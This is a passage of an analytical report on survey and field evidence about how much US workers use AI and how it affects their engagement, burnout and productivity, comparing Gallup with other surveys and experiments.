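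Even if plans caused the entire 27-point difference, they would explain only a small part of the growth in use. The share of employees reporting a plan rose 11 points between mid-2024 and late 2025, which would account for about 3 points (27% of 11) of the roughly 14-point rise in frequent use.

It would be better to test whether people use AI more after they first report a plan. The panel data should allow this, but Makridis reports the 27 points only as a comparison between different people. The consulting firm BCG (2026) calls strategic clarity the driving force behind long-term success with AI, based on a survey of almost 12,000 workers in more than a dozen markets. A larger survey doesn't solve the problem, because it still compares people who differ in other ways.

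### Engagement and burnout

Makridis did compare the same people over time when he studied engagement, Gallup's term for involvement in and enthusiasm for one's work. He measured it by averaging answers to four survey items: knowing what is expected, doing what one does best, having someone encourage one's development, and feeling that one's opinions count. He also looked at burnout and job satisfaction.

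He measures differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

The table shows the difference between frequent users and non-users when there is no clear plan, and how much that difference changes when there is one. Standard errors are in brackets.

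| Outcome | Comparison | Frequent use without a plan | Change with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Different people | −0.014 (0.024) | +0.213 (0.038) |
| Engagement | Same person over time | +0.011 (0.022) | +0.064 (0.029) |
| Burnout | Different people | +0.115 (0.024) | −0.074 (0.039) |
| Burnout | Same person over time | +0.047 (0.026) | −0.048 (0.034) |
| Satisfaction | Different people | −0.054 (0.024) | +0.144 (0.038) |
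| Satisfaction | Same person over time | −0.036 (0.024) | +0.041 (0.032) |

Employees who use AI frequently are more engaged than other employees only where there is a clear plan. But ambitious people might use AI more, choose better employers and be more engaged whatever the plan. Makridis therefore uses "fixed effects", which amounts to comparing an employee's engagement in rounds when they use AI frequently and report a plan with the same employee's engagement in other rounds. This removes the influence of anything about the person that stays the same, such as temperament or schooling. He also removes changes that affect everyone in a given round.

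The extra engagement then falls by 70%, from 0.213 to 0.064. Lasting differences between people probably explain much of the fall. Random errors in the answers may also contribute, because they matter more when each person's AI use changes little between rounds. The 95% range for the remaining effect is about 0.01 to 0.12, so a small benefit is likely but not certain. The effects of a plan on burnout and satisfaction are no longer distinguishable from zero.

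Fixed effects still don't account for some changes in a person's circumstances. For example, a new manager might explain the AI plan well and also treat people better, which would raise engagement even if AI made no difference.

Makridis also examined each of Gallup's twelve engagement items separately. The clearest result was for having the materials and equipment to do the job. Frequent users without a plan rated this 0.093 standard deviations lower than they did when not using AI, and a plan more than offset the difference (+0.150, with a standard error of 0.043). The benefit may therefore come from employers supplying proper tools along with the plan. Makridis's model also predicts that AI use makes people less sure of their role without a plan and surer with one, but his results don't show this switch. Frequent users rated knowing what is expected slightly lower than they did when not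 using AI, by 0.039 standard deviations without a plan and 0.012 with one. Neither the 0.039 drop nor the difference a plan made is distinguishable from zero.

Gallup's published comparisons of engagement are simpler and show much larger gaps. *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that in the first half of 2026, 48% of employees whose managers actively supported AI were engaged, compared with 30% of those who didn't report this support. Engagement was 15 points higher with a clear plan than without one, and it reached 53% among frequent AI users who had both a plan and a supportive manager.

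These gaps arise partly because the questions about engagement and AI support overlap. To measure engagement, Gallup asks employees whether someone at work encourages their development, and an employee with a good manager will tend to say yes to both that and the question about AI support. Gallup acknowledges that the six-point lead of AI-adopting organizations may reflect their industries. It is less cautious about the eight-point lead of weekly users within those organizations, calling AI use "more clearly the operating factor". But even within the same organization, leaders use AI much more than the people they manage, so users and non-users still have different jobs.

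### Employees who changed jobs

Because a new employer may have a different AI plan, Makridis repeated the analysis using only workers who changed jobs, with up to two survey rounds before the change and two after. Without a clear plan, frequent AI use was associated with burnout 0.272 standard deviations higher. With a clear plan, that difference was 0.234 smaller, or close to zero.

The first result is fairly uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.52. The offset has a standard error of 0.150, which gives a 95% range from a reduction of 0.53 to an increase of 0.06. Makridis writes that the plan "offsets most of this penalty", but the data are also compatible with the plan having no effect.

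Job changes aren't random either. Someone who leaves a badly run company for a better one may get a clear AI plan, a kinder manager and shorter hours at the same time. Burnout could also lead to AI use, if people with too much work turn to AI to cope. The survey doesn't identify employers, so Makridis infers a job change whenever someone's reported time with their employer falls by more than a year. An employee who says "ten years" in one round and "eight" in the next would count as a job changer without having moved.

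### What a randomized rollout would show

An employer could answer much of this by choosing half its teams at random, training their managers to support AI, and comparing how much the two halves use AI some months later. Because the choice was random, the two halves would be similar on average in their jobs, tools and enthusiasm, so any large difference would be due to the training. A second trial could vary whether teams receive a clear plan. The employer should measure use from software records, since TechSpot's *Americans are losing enthusiasm for their jobs* (2026) reports that some employees pretend to use AI to impress their bosses.

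Such a trial is feasible for a large company. If 56% of employees already use AI frequently, detecting a five-point rise would take roughly 1,600 people in each half (16 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.05², a standard rule of thumb). In practice it would take more, because people on the same team tend to behave alike.

There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigns company AI plans or manager support. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes the nearest large experiment, in which Microsoft and 66 large firms randomized access to Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, over six months. It didn't randomize plans or manager support. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment on structured ways of working with AI, which is closer to what a manager might teach but still doesn't test manager support.

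Employers can also push people to use AI without making the use worthwhile. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a firm that required employees to use an AI assistant, and finds that they saw the first version of the requirement as a substantial burden. The paper notes that firms may reward the number of interactions because the value of each is hard to observe.

### Engagement below 30%

Harter's *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (October 2026) linked falling engagement to the way employers introduce AI. According to the news report *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026), engagement fell from 31% in the second quarter to 29% in the August survey of 21,648 people. The share who strongly agreed that they knew what was expected of them fell from 49% to 46%, and the share who felt that someone at work cared about them fell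 from 40% to 37%. Engagement fell by five points among fully remote workers, two among hybrid workers and about one among on-site workers.

Moore (2026) claims in a headline that *US workers are less engaged at their jobs than ever* and that many "are blaming AI". Engagement was lower in 2000, at 26%, so it is not at a record low. Gallup's figures also don't show that workers blame AI, because they compare the engagement of different groups and don't measure what workers blame.

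Most of the decline also came before AI use at work became common. Engagement peaked at 36% in 2020 and had fallen to 31% by 2024, when only 12% of employees used AI frequently. New AI adoption can't explain much of the latest fall either. The share of employees whose organizations had integrated AI rose by only two points between May and August 2026. Even if every engaged employee in that additional 2% had stopped being engaged, the national engagement rate would have fallen by only about 0.6 points.

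Any larger effect would have to come from organizations that already used AI, and the surveys show some sign of one. Engagement is still higher in organizations that have adopted AI than in others, but between the second and third quarters the gap shrank from eight points to two among hybrid workers and from five to two among remote workers. It stayed at four to five points among on-site workers. Harter suggests that physical distance may make employees feel more detached, especially while their employer is introducing AI.

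These changes are hard to distinguish from chance. If the survey included 3,000 fully remote workers, half of them in AI-adopting organizations, the margin of error on the change in their lead would be about 7 points, more than twice the three-point fall. With 5,000 hybrid workers, the margin would be about 5.5 points, just under their six-point fall. Clarity about expectations had also fallen about twice as much among remote and hybrid workers as among comparable on-site workers between 2020 and 2023, before most of them used AI.

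## Do other surveys find the same?

Other national surveys also show AI use at work rising, but their newest results range from 21% to 55% of workers. Gallup's 53% is near the top. Much of the spread exists because pollsters rarely ask about the same technology over the same period.

The closest counterpart to Gallup's series is the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI since August 2024. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% in November 2025.

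Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, found in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Five months earlier, it had found that 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI.

In March 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau found that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks. In late 2025, however, only 25% of workers had used generative AI in the previous month, according to the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*. Among firms, 19.8% used AI in the spring of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a comparison for the Federal Reserve, cites a survey of executives which found that firms employing 78% of the labor force had adopted AI.

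| Survey and round | Who answers | What counts as use | Period | Sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees aged 18 and over | AI in one's role | At least a few times a year | Random panel, web | 53% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | Employed adults aged 18–64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | None given | Open online panels with quotas | 45.2% |
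| Pew, February 2026 | Adults working for pay | Chatbots "for tasks at work" | "Ever" | Random panel, web and phone | 38% |
| Pew, September 2025 | Workers with a main job | At least some work done with AI | None given | Random panel | 21% |
| Census household survey, March 2026 | Workers | AI for any of 11 tasks | None given | Random panel | 55% |
| Federal Reserve household survey, October 2025 | Workers aged 18 and over | Generative AI, leaving out search results | Previous month | Random panel, web | 25% |
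| Census Business Trends and Outlook Survey, to 3 May 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function | Previous two weeks | Sample of 1.2 million businesses | 19.8% of firms |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Executives | Any of seven AI technologies | Current use | Panel of firms | Firms with 78% of jobs |

### Growth in the same months

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a FRED data page from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has the whole Real-Time series. Five of the series' quarterly rounds overlap with Gallup's.

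| Round | Gallup total use | Real-Time Population Survey | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 35.1% | 5 |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 37.4% | 8 |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 40.7% | 5 |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 43.4% | 7 |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 45.2% | 7 |

Gallup's figure was higher every time, but the two series rose by similar amounts over the year, 12 points in Gallup's and 10 in the Real-Time series. Their quarterly changes differ more. In the fourth quarter of 2025, when Gallup's total use hardly changed, the Real-Time series had its largest quarterly gain, 3.4 points. This makes it more likely that the pause in Gallup's series was sampling error. The Real-Time series is noisy too, since each round has only 5,000 to 6,000 respondents, some of them without jobs.

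Pew's figure for workers who do at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% to 21% in about a year. Its chatbot figures are harder to compare over time. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 16% of workers used chatbots at work at least a few times a month, while the 2026 figure of 38% also includes people who use them rarely, whom Pew had earlier grouped with those who never did.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, tracks three surveys of generative AI at work and reports a recent fall in the one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues. Gallup's, Pew's and the Real-Time figures are all rising, so the fall is more likely a quirk of that survey than a change in the trend.

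### What counts as use

Gallup asks about AI in general, while Bick, Blandin and Deming ask about generative AI. The executives' survey shows how much this difference can matter, because the same people answered about both. Firms with 78% of jobs used some kind of AI, but firms with only 54% of jobs used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The broader category includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, which a factory could have used for years before ChatGPT.

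The difference is probably smaller among workers, because many people think of generative AI when they hear "AI". Gottfried and colleagues asked adults which type of AI came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). Someone who pictures a chatbot may give Gallup and the Real-Time survey the same answer.

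Survey results also depend on how much AI use it takes to be counted as a user. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter once a month counts toward Gallup's total, but could reasonably tell Pew that AI does hardly any of their work. Pew's figure for September 2025 (21%) is less than half of Gallup's August figure for total use (45%) and close to its figure for frequent use (23%).

Survey results differ less when the question covers a fixed recent period. Allen reports that in November 2025, 40.7% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs and 35.2% had used it in the previous week. In the Census household survey, 55% of workers had used AI for a listed task, and 70% of those had done so in the previous week, which is 38.5% of all workers. The two surveys' headline figures differ by 14 points but their weekly figures by only about three, and the Census survey took place four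 months later.

The surveys agree even more closely on daily use. In November 2025, it was 12% in both Gallup's survey and the Real-Time survey. In early 2026, it was 13% in Gallup's survey and about 13% in the Census Bureau's (24% of 55%). People who use AI every day count as users under almost any definition, but whether someone who tried it twice last year counts depends on the wording.

The one clear exception is NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), from a research organization at the University of Chicago. It reports that daily use at work rose from 15% in April 2025 to 22% in August, when Gallup found 10%. Like Gallup, NORC recruits its panel at random, so its sampling method doesn't obviously explain why its figure is more than twice as high.

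### Random panels and open online samples

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) is an extreme example of how open sign-up can inflate a result. The study recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and 85% of them had used ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of all adults used it. The Prolific study had first recruited a sample that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, so matching on those traits doesn't solve the problem. Its researchers suspect that the study's title, which mentioned generative AI, attracted people who were interested in it.

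The Real-Time survey also recruits from open panels, but it is presented as a labor market survey and uses quotas for more characteristics. Its results are lower than those from two of the random panels in the first table, so open recruitment doesn't always produce the highest number.

The Federal Reserve's household survey is a better test because its question is based on the Real-Time one. It found 25% in October 2025, about 16 points below the Real-Time result for November. The Federal Reserve's question covers only the previous month, but that can't explain most of the gap, since 35.2% of the Real-Time respondents had used generative AI in the previous week alone. Age also explains little of the gap. The Federal Reserve includes workers over 64, but if they are about 7% of workers and 13% of them use generative AI, leaving them out would raise the 25% to only 26%.

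A gap of at least nine points therefore remains. Some of it could come from open recruitment. But the Federal Reserve also told respondents not to count AI results in search engines. That could matter a great deal, because 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues. A nurse who looks up a drug and reads such a summary might say yes to the Real-Time question but would have to say no to the Federal Reserve's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask one sample both versions of the question.

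Pew's random panel has low participation, like Gallup's. In Pew's February survey, 12% of the people first approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to the panel joined, 40% of joiners were still active, and 87% of active members who received the survey completed it. Multiplied together, these give an overall participation rate of 3%, compared with about 4% for Gallup. Pew does more to correct for low participation by interviewing some members by phone and weighting its sample by how often people use the internet. Gallup's weighting for the workforce survey does not include internet use. If frequent internet users are overrepresented in Gallup's sample, that could explain a little of the difference between the two surveys' figures.

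### Why firms report less use than workers

A survey of firms normally counts each firm once, however many people work there. If large firms adopt AI first, most workers could work for firms that use it even though most firms don't. The next table applies invented adoption rates to the actual distribution of US firms and jobs, which Allen takes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Employees | Firms | Share of all jobs | Invented adoption rate | Adopting firms | Share of all jobs in adopting firms |
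|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 9,500 | 26.6% | 15% | 1,425 | 4.0% |
| 50–99 | 260 | 7.6% | 30% | 78 | 2.3% |
| 100–249 | 150 | 9.7% | 50% | 75 | 4.9% |
| 250 or more | 90 | 56.2% | 90% | 81 | 50.6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | – | 1,659 | about 62% |

A survey of firms would correctly show 17% adoption (1,659 of 10,000 firms). But 62% of workers would be in adopting firms, and if two thirds of those workers used AI and nobody else did, a survey of workers would correctly show 41% using it.

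Large firms' actual lead is smaller than in this example. In the Census Bureau's survey, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and under 20% of those with four or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption around the end of 2025 at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firm size therefore explains much of the gap between 18% of firms and 41% of workers, but not all of it.

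The employment-weighted 32% is close to the 38% of employees who told Gallup in late 2025 that their organization had integrated AI.

Figures in the same working paper suggest that the people answering for firms miss some use. In 23% of firms, employing 41% of workers, the respondent said that workers used AI in their tasks. If all the respondents were right, at most 41% of workers could be using AI. The Real-Time survey's 41% would require every employee of those firms to use it, and Gallup's 46% would be impossible. Government workers, who are outside a survey of businesses, use AI about as much as others, so they can't make up the difference. Either many workers overstate their use or, more plausibly, many firms' respondents don't know what their colleagues do. Allen notes that 10% to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI at all.

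Question wording also affects the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot only for advertising could answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the share of businesses reporting AI use jumping from about 10% to 17%, far more than actual adoption could have risen in so short a time.

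Bick, Blandin, Deming and two co-authors argue in that article that the gap between firms and workers was "mostly illusory". In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production. They applied that ratio to the old US figure of 7% in early 2025 and predicted a broader question would yield 34%. The new question yielded half of that, even though adoption had grown since. They point out that European firms choose from a list of eight technologies, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. The wording clearly explains part of the gap, but the failed prediction suggests "mostly" is too strong.

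The executives' survey has the opposite problem of looking very high. Allen attributes much of the difference between its 78% and the Census Bureau's 18% to the mix of firms, since 27% of the executives' firms have at least 250 employees, compared with 0.9% of all US firms. But this can be checked. Suppose that 19% of firms with under 50 employees use AI and 27% of those with 50 to 99, which fits the Census Bureau's national total. With the executives' mix of firm sizes, the Census Bureau's rates would give

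0.38 × 19% + 0.15 × 27% + 0.20 × 32% + 0.27 × 37% = 28%

The executives' survey found 69% when each firm counted equally. The mix of firms therefore explains about 8 points of the difference, and the other 40 or so must have other causes. The list of seven technologies probably accounts for many of them. Executives may also know more about their firms than the people who fill in Census forms, or, as Allen suggests, they may feel pressure to present their firms as up to date.

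### Unnoticed, hidden and exaggerated use

Workers can use AI without knowing it. EIG (2026), a think tank that studies the US economy, warns that surveys may underestimate the spread of AI because specialized software often has it built in. In the WCBM report, Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins University argues that Gallup's figures are probably too low for this reason. But Gallup's broad definition can also make the figures too high if people count ordinary automation as AI. Nobody has measured which error is larger. If surveys counted everyone who uses software with AI built in, almost everyone with a computer would eventually count as an AI user.

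People may also hide their AI use. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own use of AI and their classmates'. The students put their classmates' use about 30 points higher than their own. The researchers attribute the gap to shame, but KQED points out that students could instead be overestimating their classmates' use. That could happen because classmates who talk about AI are easier to notice than those who don't use it.

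In the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might instead overreport their use, because most employers now want them to use AI. Alex Imas, who co-wrote the study, agreed that the context matters. Gallup's respondents answer a web form that their employers never see, so they have less reason to overstate or understate their use than they would in a company survey.

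Some of the measured growth could come from changes in how honestly people answer. Allen suggests that people may have hesitated to admit using AI in the early years, when companies worried about security, and may now feel pressure to say they use it. Suppose one in five users hid their use in May 2023 and nobody did by August 2026. The true share in May 2023 would then have been about 26% (21 divided by 0.8) instead of Gallup's 21%. The rise to 53% would be 27 points instead of 32, so even that much concealment would account for only a small part of the growth.

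Usage logs could settle some of these questions, but there seems to be no published study comparing a national sample of workers' answers with their logs. Voncken's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (2025), compared people's reported use with logs they volunteered. People willing to share their chat history may not be typical, and those who conceal their use would be the least likely to volunteer.

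Research on other software shows that people both overestimate and underestimate their use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites earlier findings that Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated how often they visited, and that TikTok users tended to overestimate their time. If AI users also forget short visits, some daily users will tell Gallup that they use AI a few times a week. Gallup's figure for total use should be less affected, because people only need to remember using AI a few times in a year.

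Chat logs from AI companies don't rely on people's memory, but they can't replace a survey. Dolan (2026), in *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job*, explains that the logs lack information about the user's occupation. They also leave out people who never use the product, so they can't show what share of workers use it.

### Which workers come first in every survey

The surveys agree much more on which industries use AI most than on how many people use it. The figures here are for late 2025. Allen gives the growth in manufacturing but not the level, which can be calculated from the two growth figures.

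| Industry | Gallup total use | Real-Time Population Survey | Census, share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology or information | 77% | 70% | 37% |
| Finance | 64% | 63% | 30% |
| Professional services | 62% | 62% | 33% |
| Manufacturing | about 41–43% | about 40% | about 12% |
| Hotels and restaurants | – | 21% | 8% |
| All | 46% | 41% | 18% |

Gallup's percentages are within about two points of the Real-Time survey's in finance, professional services and manufacturing, although the two surveys define AI and recruit people differently. The Census Bureau's percentages are much lower, but the industries are in almost the same order.

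AI use also rises with education in other surveys. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used generative AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high school education. The Census Bureau found a similar pattern for individual tasks. For example, 46% of graduates used AI to summarize or translate information, compared with 16% of workers who had not gone beyond high school.

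Results by age are less consistent. Makridis found that frequent use falls steadily with age, and Pew's earlier survey showed above-average chatbot use at work among workers under 30. But the Federal Reserve found that 20% of workers under 30 used AI, compared with 31% of those aged 30 to 44 and 28% of those aged 45 to 59. Only the low use among the oldest workers appears in both Makridis's results and the Federal Reserve's, so no single survey is enough to show that young people lead in using AI at work.

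Comparisons within a survey are therefore much more reliable than any single estimate of how many workers use AI. In the worker surveys for the first half of 2026, the share using AI ranged from 38% to 55%, and the lowest figure covers only chatbots. Gallup's figure of 43% for the public sector in late 2025 depends just as much on the question's wording. If government employees had answered the other surveys' questions as workers in general did, their share would have been about 38% in the Real-Time survey and less than 25% in the Federal Reserve's.

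## What do workers use AI for, and does it make them more productive?

Workers use AI mostly to write and to look things up. In organizations that have adopted it, about two in three employees say it makes them more productive. Workers estimate modest time savings, averaging about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week across everyone with a job. Executives report much smaller gains for their firms.

### What people do with AI

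Kemp lists the main uses among AI users in the second quarter of 2026. The last column gives the share of each group who said AI had a positive effect on their productivity.

| Use | Share of AI users | Positive effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 51% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 65% |
| General assistance or problem-solving | 39% | – |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 75% |
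| Presentations | 17% | 76% |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 77% |

Since 52% of employees used AI that quarter, about 27% of the workforce used it to write or edit and 8% used it to code. People could name several uses but rated AI's effect as a whole, so a programmer who also drafts emails with AI counts in two rows with the same rating. The ratings show how many people see a benefit, not how large it is, so they don't establish Kemp's claim that coding and automation users report "the largest productivity gains".

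Frequent users do more of everything with AI than occasional users do. They are more likely to use it for coding (22% against 8%), automating processes (21% against 8%), and scheduling and project management (21% against 9%). Kemp takes this as a sign that frequent users apply AI to specific functions of their jobs. Part of the gap must come from differences in their jobs, because programmers have more reason than most people to use AI every day.

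Gallup's categories describe activities, and the same activity can be part of very different kinds of work. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under editing written materials, though only 2.4% of workers have occupations that officially include that task. Other workers edit as part of a larger task, such as drafting a contract or writing up research.

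Their own survey asked about particular tasks. Among people who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used generative AI to do it, as did 61% of those who prepare research reports and 55% of those who develop marketing plans. Nobody in the survey used it to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients, but some tasks had as few as 20 answers, and zero users out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

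In November 2026, Gallup published *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing than before they began using AI at work. Most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they use. The reported time savings are more believable because searching and writing are the two activities for which people most often use AI. But the answers come only from frequent users, some of whom had to remember how they worked two or three years earlier.

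### How employees rate the effect

In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees in AI-adopting organizations said AI had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, including 17% who called it "extremely positive". The February results were almost the same, at 65% and 16%, and Kemp reports that fewer than one in ten saw a negative effect. These figures include employees who rarely or never use AI. AI-adopting organizations employed 47% of workers in May, so the 65% represents about 31% of all workers.

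Only 14% of employees in these organizations strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup contrasts this with the 65% and concludes that AI mostly improves existing ways of working. That may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 65% includes all positive answers to one question while the 14% includes only the strongest answer to another. Counting only the strongest answer to each question gives 17% and 14%.

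Among workers who use AI, 21% of leaders said it had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of individual contributors. Healthcare, technical and professional workers were the most positive. Service workers and office administrative staff were more likely to see little effect, or a negative one. Clerical workers also use AI less than would be expected from their tasks, and a poor experience with it could be one reason.

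Ratings rise with the number of things people use AI for, from 45% positive among those with one or two uses to 90% among those with seven or more. Kemp warns that this alone doesn't prove that adding uses brings greater benefits, because people who find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it, and some jobs offer more opportunities than others.

An invented example shows how far differences between jobs could go. Suppose 90% of AI users in well-suited jobs rate AI positively, and 40% of users in other jobs do, however many uses they have. Adding a use then changes nobody's rating. Gallup's results would still appear if people in well-suited jobs made up these shares of each group:

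| Number of uses | Positive rating in Gallup's survey | Share in well-suited jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 45% | 10% |
| 3–4 | 66% | 52% |
| 5–6 | 78% | 76% |
| 7 or more | 90% | 100% |

The real differences between jobs are probably less regular, and some of the slope may well be causal. Experience could also contribute. Bick and colleagues found that people who had already used generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. The more experienced users may also have become better at using it. Gallup could learn more by checking whether panel members' ratings rise when they add uses between rounds.

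### How much time AI saves

The Real-Time Population Survey collects estimates of hours instead of ratings. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI for work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as saving no time. By this measure, generative AI saved 2.17% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41% in late 2024.

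The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds that workers spent 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI that quarter, and 39.2% had used it for work in the previous week. The last column assumes that those users work average hours.

| Q2 2026 | Share of all work hours | Average worker, 40-hour week | Average user that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent with generative AI | 6.3% | 2 hours 31 minutes | 6 hours 26 minutes |
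| Time saved | 2.17% | 52 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

People save about 21 minutes for each hour they spend working with AI, so work that would have taken 81 minutes takes 60. That saving is believable for tasks that suit AI.

AI saves some workers far more time than others. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults from summer 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

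These answers imply an average saving of at least 58 minutes a week across all workers (9% saving eight hours and another 24% saving one hour), and the average of the answers is probably well above that. The Real-Time survey's lower figure may partly reflect its answer options, which stop at "more than 4" hours. Someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves fifteen, so the average depends on the value the researchers assign to that group.

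People can also be wrong about whether AI saves them any time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 real tasks. As Dubach recounts, the developers took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

That trial tested tools that are badly out of date. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much more. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones it helped most. METR also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The trial's lesson about self-assessment still applies to surveys, because someone who never does the same task with and without AI has to guess how long it would have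 taken without it.

Other experiments give better reason to believe workers when they say AI saves them time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers completed isolated coding tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. Researchers have also found productivity gains in customer support and in a randomized trial of writing assignments. The 52 minutes could still be too high or too low, but the true saving is unlikely to be zero.

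### What executives report

Executives report much smaller effects on productivity. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected the firm's productivity, defined as sales volume per employee, over the previous three years.

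| Country | No effect in the past three years | Average expected gain over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | 2.3% |
| Germany | 91% | 0.9% |
| Britain | 89% | 1.9% |
| Australia | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 89% | 1.4% |

The average gain so far was 0.29%, but this is a rough estimate because the executives chose between broad categories. Yotzov and colleagues counted every "small" gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. If all of the 11% who reported some effect had chosen a small gain, the average would have been 0.28%, so the result depends heavily on the assumed 2.5%.

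US workers reported saving about 2.0% of their hours in late 2025, roughly seven times the executives' average. Both answers could be honest, because an executive could reasonably describe a small gain as "no effect". A firm that gained 2% over three years gained about 0.7% a year, and sales per employee often change by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. The executive survey is good evidence that most firms did not see large gains before 2026, but it could easily have missed small ones.

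US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3% over the next three years, which is close to the time workers say they already save. Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives in these panels are good at forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but forecasting the effect of a fast-changing technology over three years is much harder.

### What happened to actual output

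The best records of output come from software development, where computers log each step. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

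The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters already produced far more before they had the tools.

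Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with experience. The company approached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the estimated gain at the observed level of use was 50% rather than 100%. At most a fifth of the increase came from people working more days. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

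The extra code also created more work for reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but some problems in code take longer than a few months to appear.

The company was unusually well placed to benefit because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Older code showed barely any gain, which is a reason to expect smaller gains in government agencies that still depend on old systems. He and colleagues mention one public-sector study of AI coding tools, which found no significant change.

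*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched AI users with similar developers. Commits, the individual changes that a developer saves, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. An increase in commits doesn't necessarily mean that developers finished more products.

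Releases increased much less than coding activity. MIT Sloan reports that coding activity rose 180%, while the number of projects rose 50% and releases rose 30%. IT Brew reports that, for one kind of tool, lines of code rose 741%, pull requests 65% and releases 20%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but no increase in total usage.

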